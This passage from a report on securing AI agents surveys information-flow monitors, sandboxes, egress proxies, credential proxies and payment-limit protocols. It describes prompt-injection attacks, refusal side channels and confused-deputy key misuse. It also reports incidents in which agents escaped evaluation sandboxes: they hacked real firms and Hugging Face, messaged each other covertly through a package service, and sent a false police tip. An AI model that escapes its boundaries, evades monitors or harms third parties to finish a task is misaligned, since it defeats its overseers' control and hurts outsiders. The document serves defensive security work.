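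FORGE's guarantee depends on a complete record. If a link is missing, the monitor can fail to detect an attack, whereas an unnecessary link can only make it too strict. The monitor also can't check an action that bypasses the software it watches, such as a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly.

### Values an agent may read but not pass on

An agent may have good reason to read data that it isn't allowed to send on. For example, a customer's income may be relevant to a loan but should not go to a marketing service. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that exploits this difference without making the agent use the wrong tool. They asked models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income and occupation were in the prompt. A memo in the same prompt claimed that the offer required these details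 for a reason such as a compliance check.

The researchers tested every combination of six levels of pressure in the memo and four levels of privacy instruction on five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, for a total of 120 sessions. The models leaked protected details into the tool call in half of the sessions, ranging from 20.8 to 75.0 percent depending on the configuration. Sessions with a leak exposed an average of 3.25 of the four details. The share of sessions with a leak was 66.7 percent under the weakest privacy instructions and 26.7 percent under the strictest. Under the strictest instructions, the DeepSeek models leaked nothing, but the Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

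Dong and colleagues' remedy is a monitor that checks, for each argument, whether the policy allows this detail to go into this field, for this purpose and to this destination. A gate that only checks whether the agent may call the offer tool can't distinguish permitted uses of a detail from forbidden ones. The leak rates measure what the models proposed, so they support the need for such a monitor but don't show how accurate it is. They are also too rough to rank the models, because each configuration had only 24 sessions.

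### Paraphrase and spreading labels

The simplest way to track data is to look for the original text in the arguments of later tool calls. If the agent read "income: 18,000 euros" and a tool call contains "18,000", the monitor can connect the two. But a model can write "a customer on a tight budget", which reveals much the same thing and shares no words with the source. Text matching can also fail when the model translates the data, summarizes it or does arithmetic on it.

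FIDES and FORGE treat everything a model writes as depending on everything it has read, instead of matching text. Paraphrasing then can't remove a label, but labels spread quickly. An agent that reads an advertisement may be unable to pay an unrelated bill later that day. The ordinary agent's fall from 98.8 to 37.5 percent on banking tasks shows how much this can hurt performance.

Hiding values and setting a rule for each argument both slow the spread of labels. Costa and colleagues also discuss a more precise method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for a smaller set of messages that produces a similar answer. The model answers again from that set alone, and the new answer gets only the labels of those messages. Alternatively, the operator can treat a document as trusted if a detector finds no planted instructions in it. Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee,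 since the label is then only as reliable as the detector. The filters at bunq, for example, let the malicious description through.

An agent can also reveal secrets through its choice of actions, which labels don't track. Suppose it reads a salary, then opens one web page if the figure is above 50,000 euros and another if it is below. Neither address contains the salary, but the owner of the pages learns whether it is above or below 50,000. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of calls, changing the secret data doesn't change what an outsider can see in the results. The outsider may still learn from which sequence the agent chose. No monitor can exactly enforce a stronger rule that also covers this choice, because information flow is not a safety property. Costa and colleagues say that a strict substitute would essentially forbid every publicly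 visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

### False data from a trusted source

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of a maintenance agent that receives an estimate that a healthy machine has three cycles left. The estimate passes a provenance check because it comes from the proper source and the agent is allowed to use it. But someone may have tampered with the sensor readings behind it, and acting on it means replacing a healthy machine.

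Their monitor, ConfGuard, adds a check based on physics. A machine's remaining life can't rise, and it can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use (apart from a ceiling on the estimates). If the estimate suddenly drops from a hundred cycles to three, ConfGuard refers it to a person. On a standard set of turbofan engine data, the check cut a hidden attacker's reach on healthy engines from 0.529 to 0.046, while sending 2.7 percent of untampered readings to a person. It doesn't stop attacks that falsify parts of the work order other than the repair's urgency. Few agents can rely on a law of physics, but a payment service can at least compare the landlord's account number with last month's.

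Sometimes the label is wrong. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues labelled a transaction's subject line as untrusted but its amount and date as trusted, because no attack in the benchmark used those two fields. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. In a real bank, whoever sends a transfer chooses its amount as well as its description, so a stranger could trigger the password change with an unusually large payment.

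### What a refusal reveals

A blocked call returns no data, but the refusal can still reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives an example in which planted text tells an agent to read a protected password file. The gate refuses with the message "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. The planted text then tells the agent to email that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, and a tracker that labels only returned data finds no connection between the two calls. One such fact may be of little use, but an attacker can repeat the process with a hundred file names to learn which exist.

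Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal as an event in its graph and links it to the agent's next call. Later calls that use the result of that call inherit the link, so the agent can't hide the connection by first turning the refusal into a number with a calculator. The link is a guess based on timing, because nobody can tell from outside whether the refusal influenced the model. After one refusal, ARM may therefore also block an honest agent's harmless next call. In Chinaei's test, ARM stopped all three attacks and a simpler tracker stopped none, but three prepared scenarios can't show how often the guess would be wrong in ordinary work.

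A gate can also reveal less by giving the same answer for a forbidden file and a missing one. The agent then doesn't get the explanation that would help it correct a mistake, such as a mistyped file name.

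## Sandboxes and network limits around an agent

A gate can check the command an agent sends, but not everything the command does once it runs. For example, a single tool call to run the tests may start a program that opens hundreds of files, starts other programs and contacts other computers, all without another tool call. These actions all go through the operating system, so a limit set there applies no matter which program attempts them. A sandbox puts such limits on a process (a running program) and on every process it starts. Egress control limits which outside addresses those processes can contact.

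According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents need this lower boundary more than most agents because they are built to run newly written code. Once a command has started another process, the software around the agent can no longer observe or control that process. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to run a restricted one.

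### A test script in a sandbox

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's tests fail, and the agent runs the project's test script. An attacker has hidden a few lines of code in one of the shop's software libraries to copy login keys to his server. The gate allows the command because the agent is supposed to run tests.

GitLab, a service on which companies store and test their software, runs its agents in a sandbox. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists the file and network rules. A script run by an agent may write to the project's folder and to /tmp, a folder for temporary files, so it can save its test report. If hidden lines in the script try to open the folder that holds SSH keys, which give access to other computers, the operating system returns an error, no matter how many programs lie between the agent's command and the attempt.

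Programs also inherit settings called environment variables, which often contain passwords. GitLab's sandbox passes on only the variables that the agent platform and Git, the version-control program, need to run.

Process isolation limits what else the script can affect on the same machine. Linux can give a group of processes its own view of the system, called a namespace. One kind of namespace determines which folders those processes can see, and another determines which other processes they can address. A script confined in both ways can't stop a program outside its group or read that program's memory.

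The sandbox lets the script reach the network only through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the script if the requested host is on a list. GitLab's default list contains the machine itself, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agent, so the script cannot connect to the stranger's server. It also cannot download a missing library from a public registry unless someone has added that registry to the list.

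The list limits the script only if the script can't bypass the proxy. NVIDIA recommends restricting the servers that translate host names into addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. Docker's *Local policy* describes a sandbox in which no rule can permit UDP or ICMP, two kinds of network traffic that web connections through a proxy don't need.

### What each kind of isolation relies on

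Programs open files and start processes through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers, system-call filters and virtual machines differ in how much of the kernel a hostile program can reach, and therefore in what belongs to the trusted computing base.

| Boundary | What the confined program can reach | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, through ordinary system calls | The host's kernel and the software that sets up the container |
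| Container with a system-call filter | The parts of the host's kernel behind the permitted calls | The filter, its list, and the kernel code behind the permitted calls |
| Virtual machine | A kernel of its own | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, its simulated devices, and the processor |

A container is a group of processes with their own namespaces. It starts quickly and uses little memory, but a fault in the shared kernel may let a program escape the container. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the 1972 panel that reviewed GCOS III thought anyone could verify, although one machine uses only part of that code.

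A system-call filter blocks calls the program doesn't need, which reduces the risk from flaws in the kernel code that handles those calls. Protecting particular files also requires file rules. A standard Linux filter can detect an attempt to open a file, but it can't read the file's name, which is stored in the program's memory.

In a virtual machine, a program that takes over its kernel still controls only that machine. To get out, it must exploit a fault in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, which usually contain much less code than a full kernel. NVIDIA recommends this separation for coding agents. It takes extra memory and startup time, though stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs need less of both. None of these boundaries limits network access by itself, so a program in a perfectly isolated virtual machine with an open internet connection can still attack a stranger's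 server.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

In its guidance, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection.

Network limits should block all connections except those to known-good destinations. An open connection lets an attacker control the machine remotely or copy its data. Developers' machines often contain access keys and unpublished source code, sometimes in the folder where the agent works.

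**The sandbox should block writes outside the agent's workspace**, because some files there run automatically. For example, if an agent adds a line to the file that a command window runs when it opens, that line will run the next time the programmer opens one, outside the sandbox and with all of the programmer's permissions. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but doesn't consider it mandatory.

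**The sandbox should block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can contain hooks, which are commands that the software around the agent runs at certain events, such as when the user submits a request. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can run its own commands without the sandbox's limits. The files may also list the commands the agent may use without asking. If the files are part of a shared project, one malicious change can affect everyone who copies the project.

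This last control addresses the question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara, whether a user who isn't on the list can change it. NVIDIA doesn't even let the user approve such a change when the agent proposes it. The user has to edit the file by hand, so one careless click can't remove the limit.

GitLab's arrangement is less strict. Its *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* puts a project's network rules in a file within the project, protected by restrictions on who may change the main version and by approval of proposed changes. An agent that can write in the project's folder may be able to draft looser rules for itself, and the protection then depends on a reviewer noticing them. An administrator can avoid this by choosing a strict mode, in which a project may block more hosts but can't add any to the administrator's list. The agent can't change the settings of a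 sandbox that is already running, because they are in a folder where it can't write.

The mandatory controls leave one important route open. The agent must be able to write code in its workspace, and the programmer will probably run that code later on an unrestricted machine. NVIDIA says its guidance doesn't cover the risk of wrong or manipulated output and leaves that risk to the user. Someone still has to review the code or run it in a sandbox too.

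### Allowed hosts extend the agent's reach

An agent can use every host on its network allowlist, and can misuse any host in which it or an attacker finds a fault. InfoQ (2026) makes this point about package registries, source-control systems and internal services. Unlike conventional software, an agent can also look on its own for unintended uses of an approved service.

GitLab offers a recommended list of more than 100 domains for projects that need outside libraries and tools. The list includes code-hosting sites and cloud storage services where anyone can open an account. The egress proxy can tell that a program is contacting an allowed storage service, but encryption normally hides whose account will receive the data. GitLab warns that programs could use these domains to send data out, and leaves the list off by default.

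A company can reduce the risk by running its own copy of a package registry and letting the agent connect only to that copy. The copy must then also be secure against attacks by the agent, and it needs its own internet connection to fetch new packages.

### Effects on approvals and on work

To keep permission requests rare, NVIDIA suggests letting the agent read and write freely in its workspace, except for the configuration files, and asking the user only about unusual actions. Some critical files remain off limits even if the user approves. As with payment codes, each approval should cover only one action.

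NVIDIA's NemoClaw sandbox blocks connections to unlisted hosts and shows an operator the host, the port and the program that made the request. The operator is outside the sandbox, and the details come from the blocked connection instead of the agent's description of it. This arrangement worked best in the approval experiments by Kodathala and colleagues.

There are few careful measurements of how many approvals a sandbox saves or how much work it prevents. If the list of allowed hosts is too short for the job, the programmer just has to answer questions about connections instead of questions about commands.

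A sandbox can stop legitimate work. In June 2026, GitLab projects with the default settings couldn't start any agent tasks while the sandbox was on. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), a change to the default configuration had caused the fault, and the egress proxy didn't support WebSocket connections. Projects with customised agents kept working.

Smaller restrictions can also interfere with an agent's work. In GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, a developer proposed letting agents write to the usual temporary folder because language models tend to put files there. The developer rated the risk as low because each job gets a fresh folder. People have fewer reasons to switch off a sandbox that allows for how programs normally behave.

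### GitLab's sandbox fails open

GitLab's sandbox needs the program Anthropic Sandbox Runtime and permission to create namespaces. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the agent without a sandbox and writes a warning in the job's log. The network rules then have no effect, so the agent can contact any address the machine can reach. GitLab calls this a graceful fallback and says it keeps tasks running.

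This design does not meet Anderson's requirement that the check run every time. An administrator may have written a careful list of hosts and see it in the settings, but the list does not restrict agents in a project whose software image lacks the sandbox program. The warning about this appears only in the log.

GitLab has a setting that makes the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable, and projects can't turn it off. But the setting looks for the sandbox command inside the job, and a project that supplies its own software image or set-up script controls what that command does. GitLab acknowledges that the requirement "cannot guarantee isolation" for such projects. This time the failure is in tamper resistance, because the project can replace what the check relies on. A bank makes the same mistake when it relies on an app's own check that the app is genuine.

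GitLab advises limiting jobs that run without the sandbox by restricting outbound traffic on the machine or cluster that runs them, for example with a firewall. That restriction doesn't depend on anything inside the job, so it would also cover projects that control their own sandbox command.

### The open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic uses exercises in a simulated network to test how well its Claude models can break into computers. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it disclosed that models in such exercises had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside partner, was connected to the internet by mistake.

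Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In the case it judged most serious, four runs attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first review had missed.

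The models could reach the internet without defeating a sandbox boundary, because no check blocked that path. The environment didn't meet Anderson's requirement of a check on every attempt, and neither Anthropic nor its partner had verified it well enough to notice. The verification could have been simple. For example, Docker tells users of its cloud sandbox to attempt a connection from inside and read the log, because the displayed policy doesn't show every rule that applies.

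Telling the models in the prompt that they had no internet access may have made matters worse, because it often led them to treat evidence of real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes such a statement false.

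### The package service in OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection in the tests that led to its July 2026 incident, but they could install software through Artifactory, a third-party package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

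The messages began in May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had given the agents a shared login for installing packages, and they used it to write notes without needing a software flaw. OpenAI intended to keep most agents isolated from one another, but nothing enforced that rule inside Artifactory, the shared package service. Any agent with permission to write there could also communicate with other agents.

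Agents had to exploit flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. The service was allowed to fetch packages from outside, and agents got it to make other requests for them. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. At one stage, agents also gained administrator rights over the service, so they controlled part of the boundary that was supposed to confine them.

All three of Anderson's requirements had failed. The agents could tamper with the service, their requests could leave without a check on their destination, and a large commercial product contained flaws that neither OpenAI nor the manufacturer knew about. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. As the 1972 panel saw, though, testing by attack can reveal holes but can't show that none remain.

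One part of the boundary, OpenAI's network controls, held for a time. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it, and it succeeded only by going through Artifactory. The controls were independent of the sandbox, as they should have been, but both allowed access to Artifactory.

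OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed some of the messages and forbidden connections in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation and advised that it didn't have to stop. OpenAI repaired Artifactory after it broke down in early July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents found another flaw the next day. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July.

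Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved. But OpenAI asked those two to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review doesn't cover the warnings in May and June or the later activity in OpenAI's network.

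### Model behaviour as a second cause

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic revised that view in a later assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

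The researchers tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The third, an unreleased research model, had stopped by itself in the original run after realising that its target was real. It continued in most of the repeated runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

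OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models. Its agents tried to cheat by looking for the answers online, rarely gave up, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22 percent of the tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed in their messages. An impossible task can thus give an agent more reason to cross a boundary than a difficult one, because the only remaining way to get the answer may be outside that boundary.

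In OpenAI's follow-up tests, using the prompt and surrounding software from its public products reduced the tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. Even if the figure holds, a company that runs a test thousands of times still needs a boundary for the runs in which the instructions fail.

Anthropic judges that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection was therefore a necessary cause, though a model that had stopped at the first sign of a real system would have caused far less harm. Nobody could have relied on a model to stop, because Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was.

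### What the laboratories changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run these tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, with the access keys kept outside the sandbox. Before each test, testers should verify this setup and let the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the task has a solution.

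Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal exercises to stronger isolation and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It added a monitor for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the monitor detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI now requires risky or untrusted code from its models to run in a virtual machine. Two separate sets of network controls restrict that code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Other controls are meant to prevent a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services. These changes to shared services matter as much as the second set of controls, because two layers that trust the same service can fail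 together.

Both companies also use AI models to monitor what other models do and write. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the system with knowledge of the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect something new.

In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour from the July incidents. But another set, which reviews the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A firewall that blocks the connection avoids this error because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

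### Agents with permission to use the web

Some tasks need the live internet, so they can't run in a closed sandbox. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases of unintended actions by models, many of them from tests in which the models could reach real websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that models had run commands on other organisations' systems, submitted forms they shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

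Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It had been told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but it had no explicit rule against submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, all incomplete.

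ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that in a different case the same model did have an explicit instruction to fill in a form without submitting it. The model submitted the form anyway because it wrongly assumed that a confirmation page would follow. The limit was an instruction in the prompt, so it didn't meet Anderson's requirement of a check on every attempt, and neither did the code freeze at Replit. The police tip shows a different fault, because even a perfect check would have allowed it unless someone had written a rule about forms. ITmedia also describes models that got round the limits on a tool for fetching web pages, where a check existed but didn't cover every way of reaching a page.

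A list of allowed hosts can't prevent these submissions, since the form is on the same site as the pages the agent needs to read. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could allow page requests and hold form submissions for approval, because programs normally use a different type of request for each. Some websites make changes in response to an ordinary page request, so this rule would reduce the risk without removing it.

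According to The Insider, OpenAI had disclosed in September that its agents interacted in unforeseen ways with US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's and the Census Bureau's. Which requirement failed depends on whether the agents were allowed to visit those sites. If they were, the policy lacked a rule about what they could do there, as with the police tip. Otherwise, some path to the internet had no effective check.

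Ghaffary reports that Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access during testing. ITmedia describes a broader measure, in which the company will disconnect all internal evaluations from the internet until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. Anthropic would then have to postpone tests of how well a model searches the live web, or run them on stored copies of websites, where submitting a form sends nothing to the real site.

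## Keeping keys and spending limits away from the agent

A sandbox limits which computers an agent can contact, but many of those computers act only on requests that contain a password or an access key. If the agent holds the key, an attacker who takes over the agent can copy it. It is safer to let the agent request an action while a component outside it holds the key or the money the action requires.

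### One request through Cloudflare's proxy

Suppose an agent needs a file from a company's private code store on GitHub, which returns the file only if the request contains the company's key. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes sandboxes in which the agent never receives that key:

1. A program in the sandbox sends GitHub an ordinary request for the file, without a key.
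2. A proxy on the same machine, but outside the sandbox, intercepts the request.
3. The proxy runs a handler, a short program that the company wrote, which looks up the key and adds it to the request.
4. The proxy sends the request to GitHub, and GitHub accepts the key.
5. The file comes back to the sandbox, while the key stays outside.

The program encrypts its request, so the proxy has to decrypt it before adding anything. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), each sandbox gets its own certificate authority, which issues the certificates that programs use to check a website's identity. Programs in the sandbox trust this authority, so they accept the proxy in GitHub's place. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox and isn't shared with any other sandbox.

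The handler can identify which sandbox sent a request, so it can use a different key for each agent. The company can also replace a key without changing the sandboxes, because the handler uses the new key for the next request.

Vercel, a hosting company, offers a similar system that can replace a key as well as add one. This helps stop an attacker from sending stolen files to his own account on an approved service. If his code puts his key in the field that Vercel's firewall controls, the firewall overwrites it with the legitimate key.

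### What an attacker can take away

Cloudflare, which sells the proxy, compares it with two common alternatives. The simplest is to store a long-lived key in an environment variable, where programs in the sandbox can read it. The other is to give the agent a token that proves its identity, which the agent exchanges for a short-lived access token. Many services don't support that exchange, so a company may have to build it.

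Suppose an attacker controls a sandbox for two hours before the operator shuts it down and cancels its identity token. The long-lived key has 90 days left, and each access token lasts 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | What the attacker can copy | When his access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Key in an environment variable | The key, which works from any computer | After 90 days, unless someone revokes the key |
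| Short-lived tokens | The current access token, and new ones until the shutdown | Up to 15 minutes after the shutdown |
| Key held by the proxy | No key | At the shutdown |

During the two hours, though, he can do the same damage under all three arrangements if the keys carry the same permissions.

### Misusing a key without seeing it

The proxy adds the key to every request that meets the handler's conditions, no matter why the agent sent it. If planted text persuades the agent to delete the repository, GitHub receives the deletion request with a valid key. The proxy is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, so the company has to limit the key's scope (the actions it permits) as well as hide the key from the agent.

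One of Cloudflare's examples allows only GET requests, which programs normally use for reading, and logs and refuses the rest. An agent behind this rule can't delete the code store, but it can still read every private project the key opens. To restrict reading as well, a handler in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* puts the sandbox's identifier at the start of each file path, so an agent can reach only its own files in a shared store. An operator can also allow GitHub while the agent installs software and block all web requests afterwards.

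If the service offers narrower permissions, the company should also restrict the key itself, so that a mistake in the handler can't grant more access than the key allows. The handler also has to send the key only to approved servers, because including it in a request to an attacker's server gives it away. Even an approved server can reveal the key by copying the request's headers into its reply, as some testing services do.

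These proxies add keys only to web traffic. Cloudflare's *Outbound traffic* explains that handlers receive traffic only on ports 80 and 443, the usual web ports. *Sandbox auth proxy*, from the agent-tool company LangChain, describes database and SSH connections that pass through without interception. Neither proxy can add a database password, so a company that wants to hide the password from the agent has to put a web service in front of the database and keep the password there.

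### How much money an agent can lose

Money allows a more exact limit than most permissions do. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent a prepaid card with a balance B of 200 euros. If the card has no overdraft and the agent can't add money to it, then

loss ≤ B = 200 euros

The limit holds whether an attacker has taken over the agent or the model misreads every price, even if nobody notices for a month. It fails if the card refills automatically from the customer's current account, because the agent can then spend whatever is in that account, 200 euros at a time.

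A limit per hour suits an agent that works continuously. If the agent may spend at most c per hour, and someone revokes its access t hours after the trouble starts, then

loss ≤ c × t

If c is 50 euros and t is six hours, the bound is 300 euros. But if the trouble starts at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody checks until 9 am on Monday, t is 63 hours and the bound is 3,150 euros. How well the hourly limit protects the customer depends on how soon she notices the trouble, but the prepaid balance caps her loss even if she never checks. If she uses both, the smaller bound applies, which in both examples is the prepaid balance of 200 euros.

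The hourly formula also depends on how the payment service counts hours. If the allowance resets on the hour, an attacker who takes over at 10:59 can spend 50 euros immediately and another 50 at 11:00. The six hours from 10:59 include parts of seven clock hours, so the bound rises to 350 euros. The service can avoid this by limiting the total spent in any 60-minute period. In the formula, t also has to run until the revocation takes effect, not until the customer presses the button. Ten agents with separate allowances can together lose 3,000 euros in six hours.

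Neither bound limits harm that the agent does without using the card. The agent might leak the customer's documents, insult her clients by email, or accept a contract that she has to pay by invoice next month. The bounds also don't stop the agent from buying things she doesn't want. With a balance of 200 euros, it could make four useless purchases of 50 euros each.

### Accounts and cards for agents

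Some financial companies now let customers connect agents directly to their accounts. One is Meow, an American company that provides business accounts through partner banks. *AI Agent Banking Security* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes Meow's four permissions for agents: reading, transfers, cards, and billing. Meow always grants reading, and the account holder grants the other three one by one. The account holder can also set a policy, such as requiring a financial controller's approval for any wire transfer over $10,000. The policy applies equally to people and agents. Each agent has its own credential, so the account holder can cut one off without stopping the others.

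Arvanaghi acknowledges that Meow has no built-in cap. If the account holder grants transfers without setting a policy, whoever starts a transfer can also complete it, up to the account's full balance. He recommends that customers begin with read-only access, which he says leaves "no injection to defend against". This overstates the protection, because a two-cent transfer turned bunq's assistant against the customer when all the assistant did was look up transactions.

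Callsign, which sells fraud controls to banks, lists other accounts of this kind. Robinhood lets agents trade shares and spend on a virtual card. In June 2026, Coinbase launched a service that connects an agent to a funded account, from which it can trade and pay. Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transfer, so the account balance matters more than it does with a card. The balance works as a limit only if the customer opens a separate account for the agent and moves in no more than she can afford to lose.

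Qonto, a European business-banking company, lets an agent issue cards and change their limits. These limits constrain the agent only if a person has to approve any increase, since an attacker may control the agent. Callsign reports that researchers at the security company Zscaler manipulated four of 26 AI models into making payments in controlled tests.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard launched Agent Pay and its Agentic Tokens in April 2025 (Mastercard, 2025). The tokens extend a method already used for contactless phone payments, in which a substitute number replaces the real card number. The agent pays with the substitute, so it never needs the card number.

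Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* says that the company registers and verifies each agent before it may use such tokens. Like Visa's signed requests, registration identifies the agent but doesn't limit what it buys, so the limits have to come from the token. According to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained*, a vendor's description, each token belongs to one agent and has limits per session and per merchant. The agent presents the token at checkout, and Eco reports that Mastercard's own systems check the policy and how recently the cardholder gave consent before approving the payment.

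Suppose a token lets an agent spend up to 100 euros at one shoe shop. If the agent tries to buy a 900-euro watch there, Mastercard should refuse the payment, regardless of what the agent has read. The token doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong shoes for 95 euros.

### One purchase through AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign the limits. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, supported its launch in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added payments that an agent makes while the user is away, according to Google. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group there is developing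 it together with a related Mastercard framework.

AP2 calls its signed authorisations mandates. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to buy certain shoes when the price drops below $100. Before she leaves, she approves two "open" mandates on the trusted surface, which no language model may control. One names the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other sets the maximum amount and can restrict who receives the money. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

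The price falls to $95 a few days later. The shop signs the exact order, and the agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. A hash ties both mandates to the order the shop signed. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, issues a payment token only if the payment meets the limits in the user's open mandate. The shop checks the order against her list, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. If the agent had signed an order for $120, the wallet should refuse to issue a token even though the agent's signature would be genuine.

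AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and requires designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires ordinary deterministic code to do all the checks. A verifier must also refuse any mandate that contains a type of limit it doesn't recognise.

The user sets the limits, but the shopping agent drafts the mandates. If a compromised agent writes $1,000 instead of $100, the user has to notice it on the screen. The trusted surface can be part of the same company's app as the agent, and the protocol allows one company to play every role. A company that does this must keep the signing key and the checks out of the model's reach, because no other company will catch its mistakes.

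### Where AP2's limits may fail

A compromised agent could use one open mandate to sign orders of $95 with three shops, totaling $285. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to sign overlapping orders, but makes rejecting them optional ("MAY") for wallets, networks and processors. The required check is therefore left to the agent it is meant to restrict. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each order before the agent's key signs it, which at least takes the decision away from the model. The wallet is better placed to catch overlapping orders because all three payments pass through it. For repeated purchases with a total budget, AP2 does require the verifier to keep a running total.

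The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes 10000 to mean $100 and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $10,000.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2. Most are in Google's sample code, so they matter mainly if companies copy it. One of the 14 is a gap between checking a payment token and redeeming it, the same kind of flaw that let two transfers of 600 euros pass a limit of 1,000. The study traces three problems to the specification itself, including payee limits that nobody enforces. AP2's documentation does require verifiers to enforce any list of payees in the mandate, but the list is optional, which may explain the disagreement.

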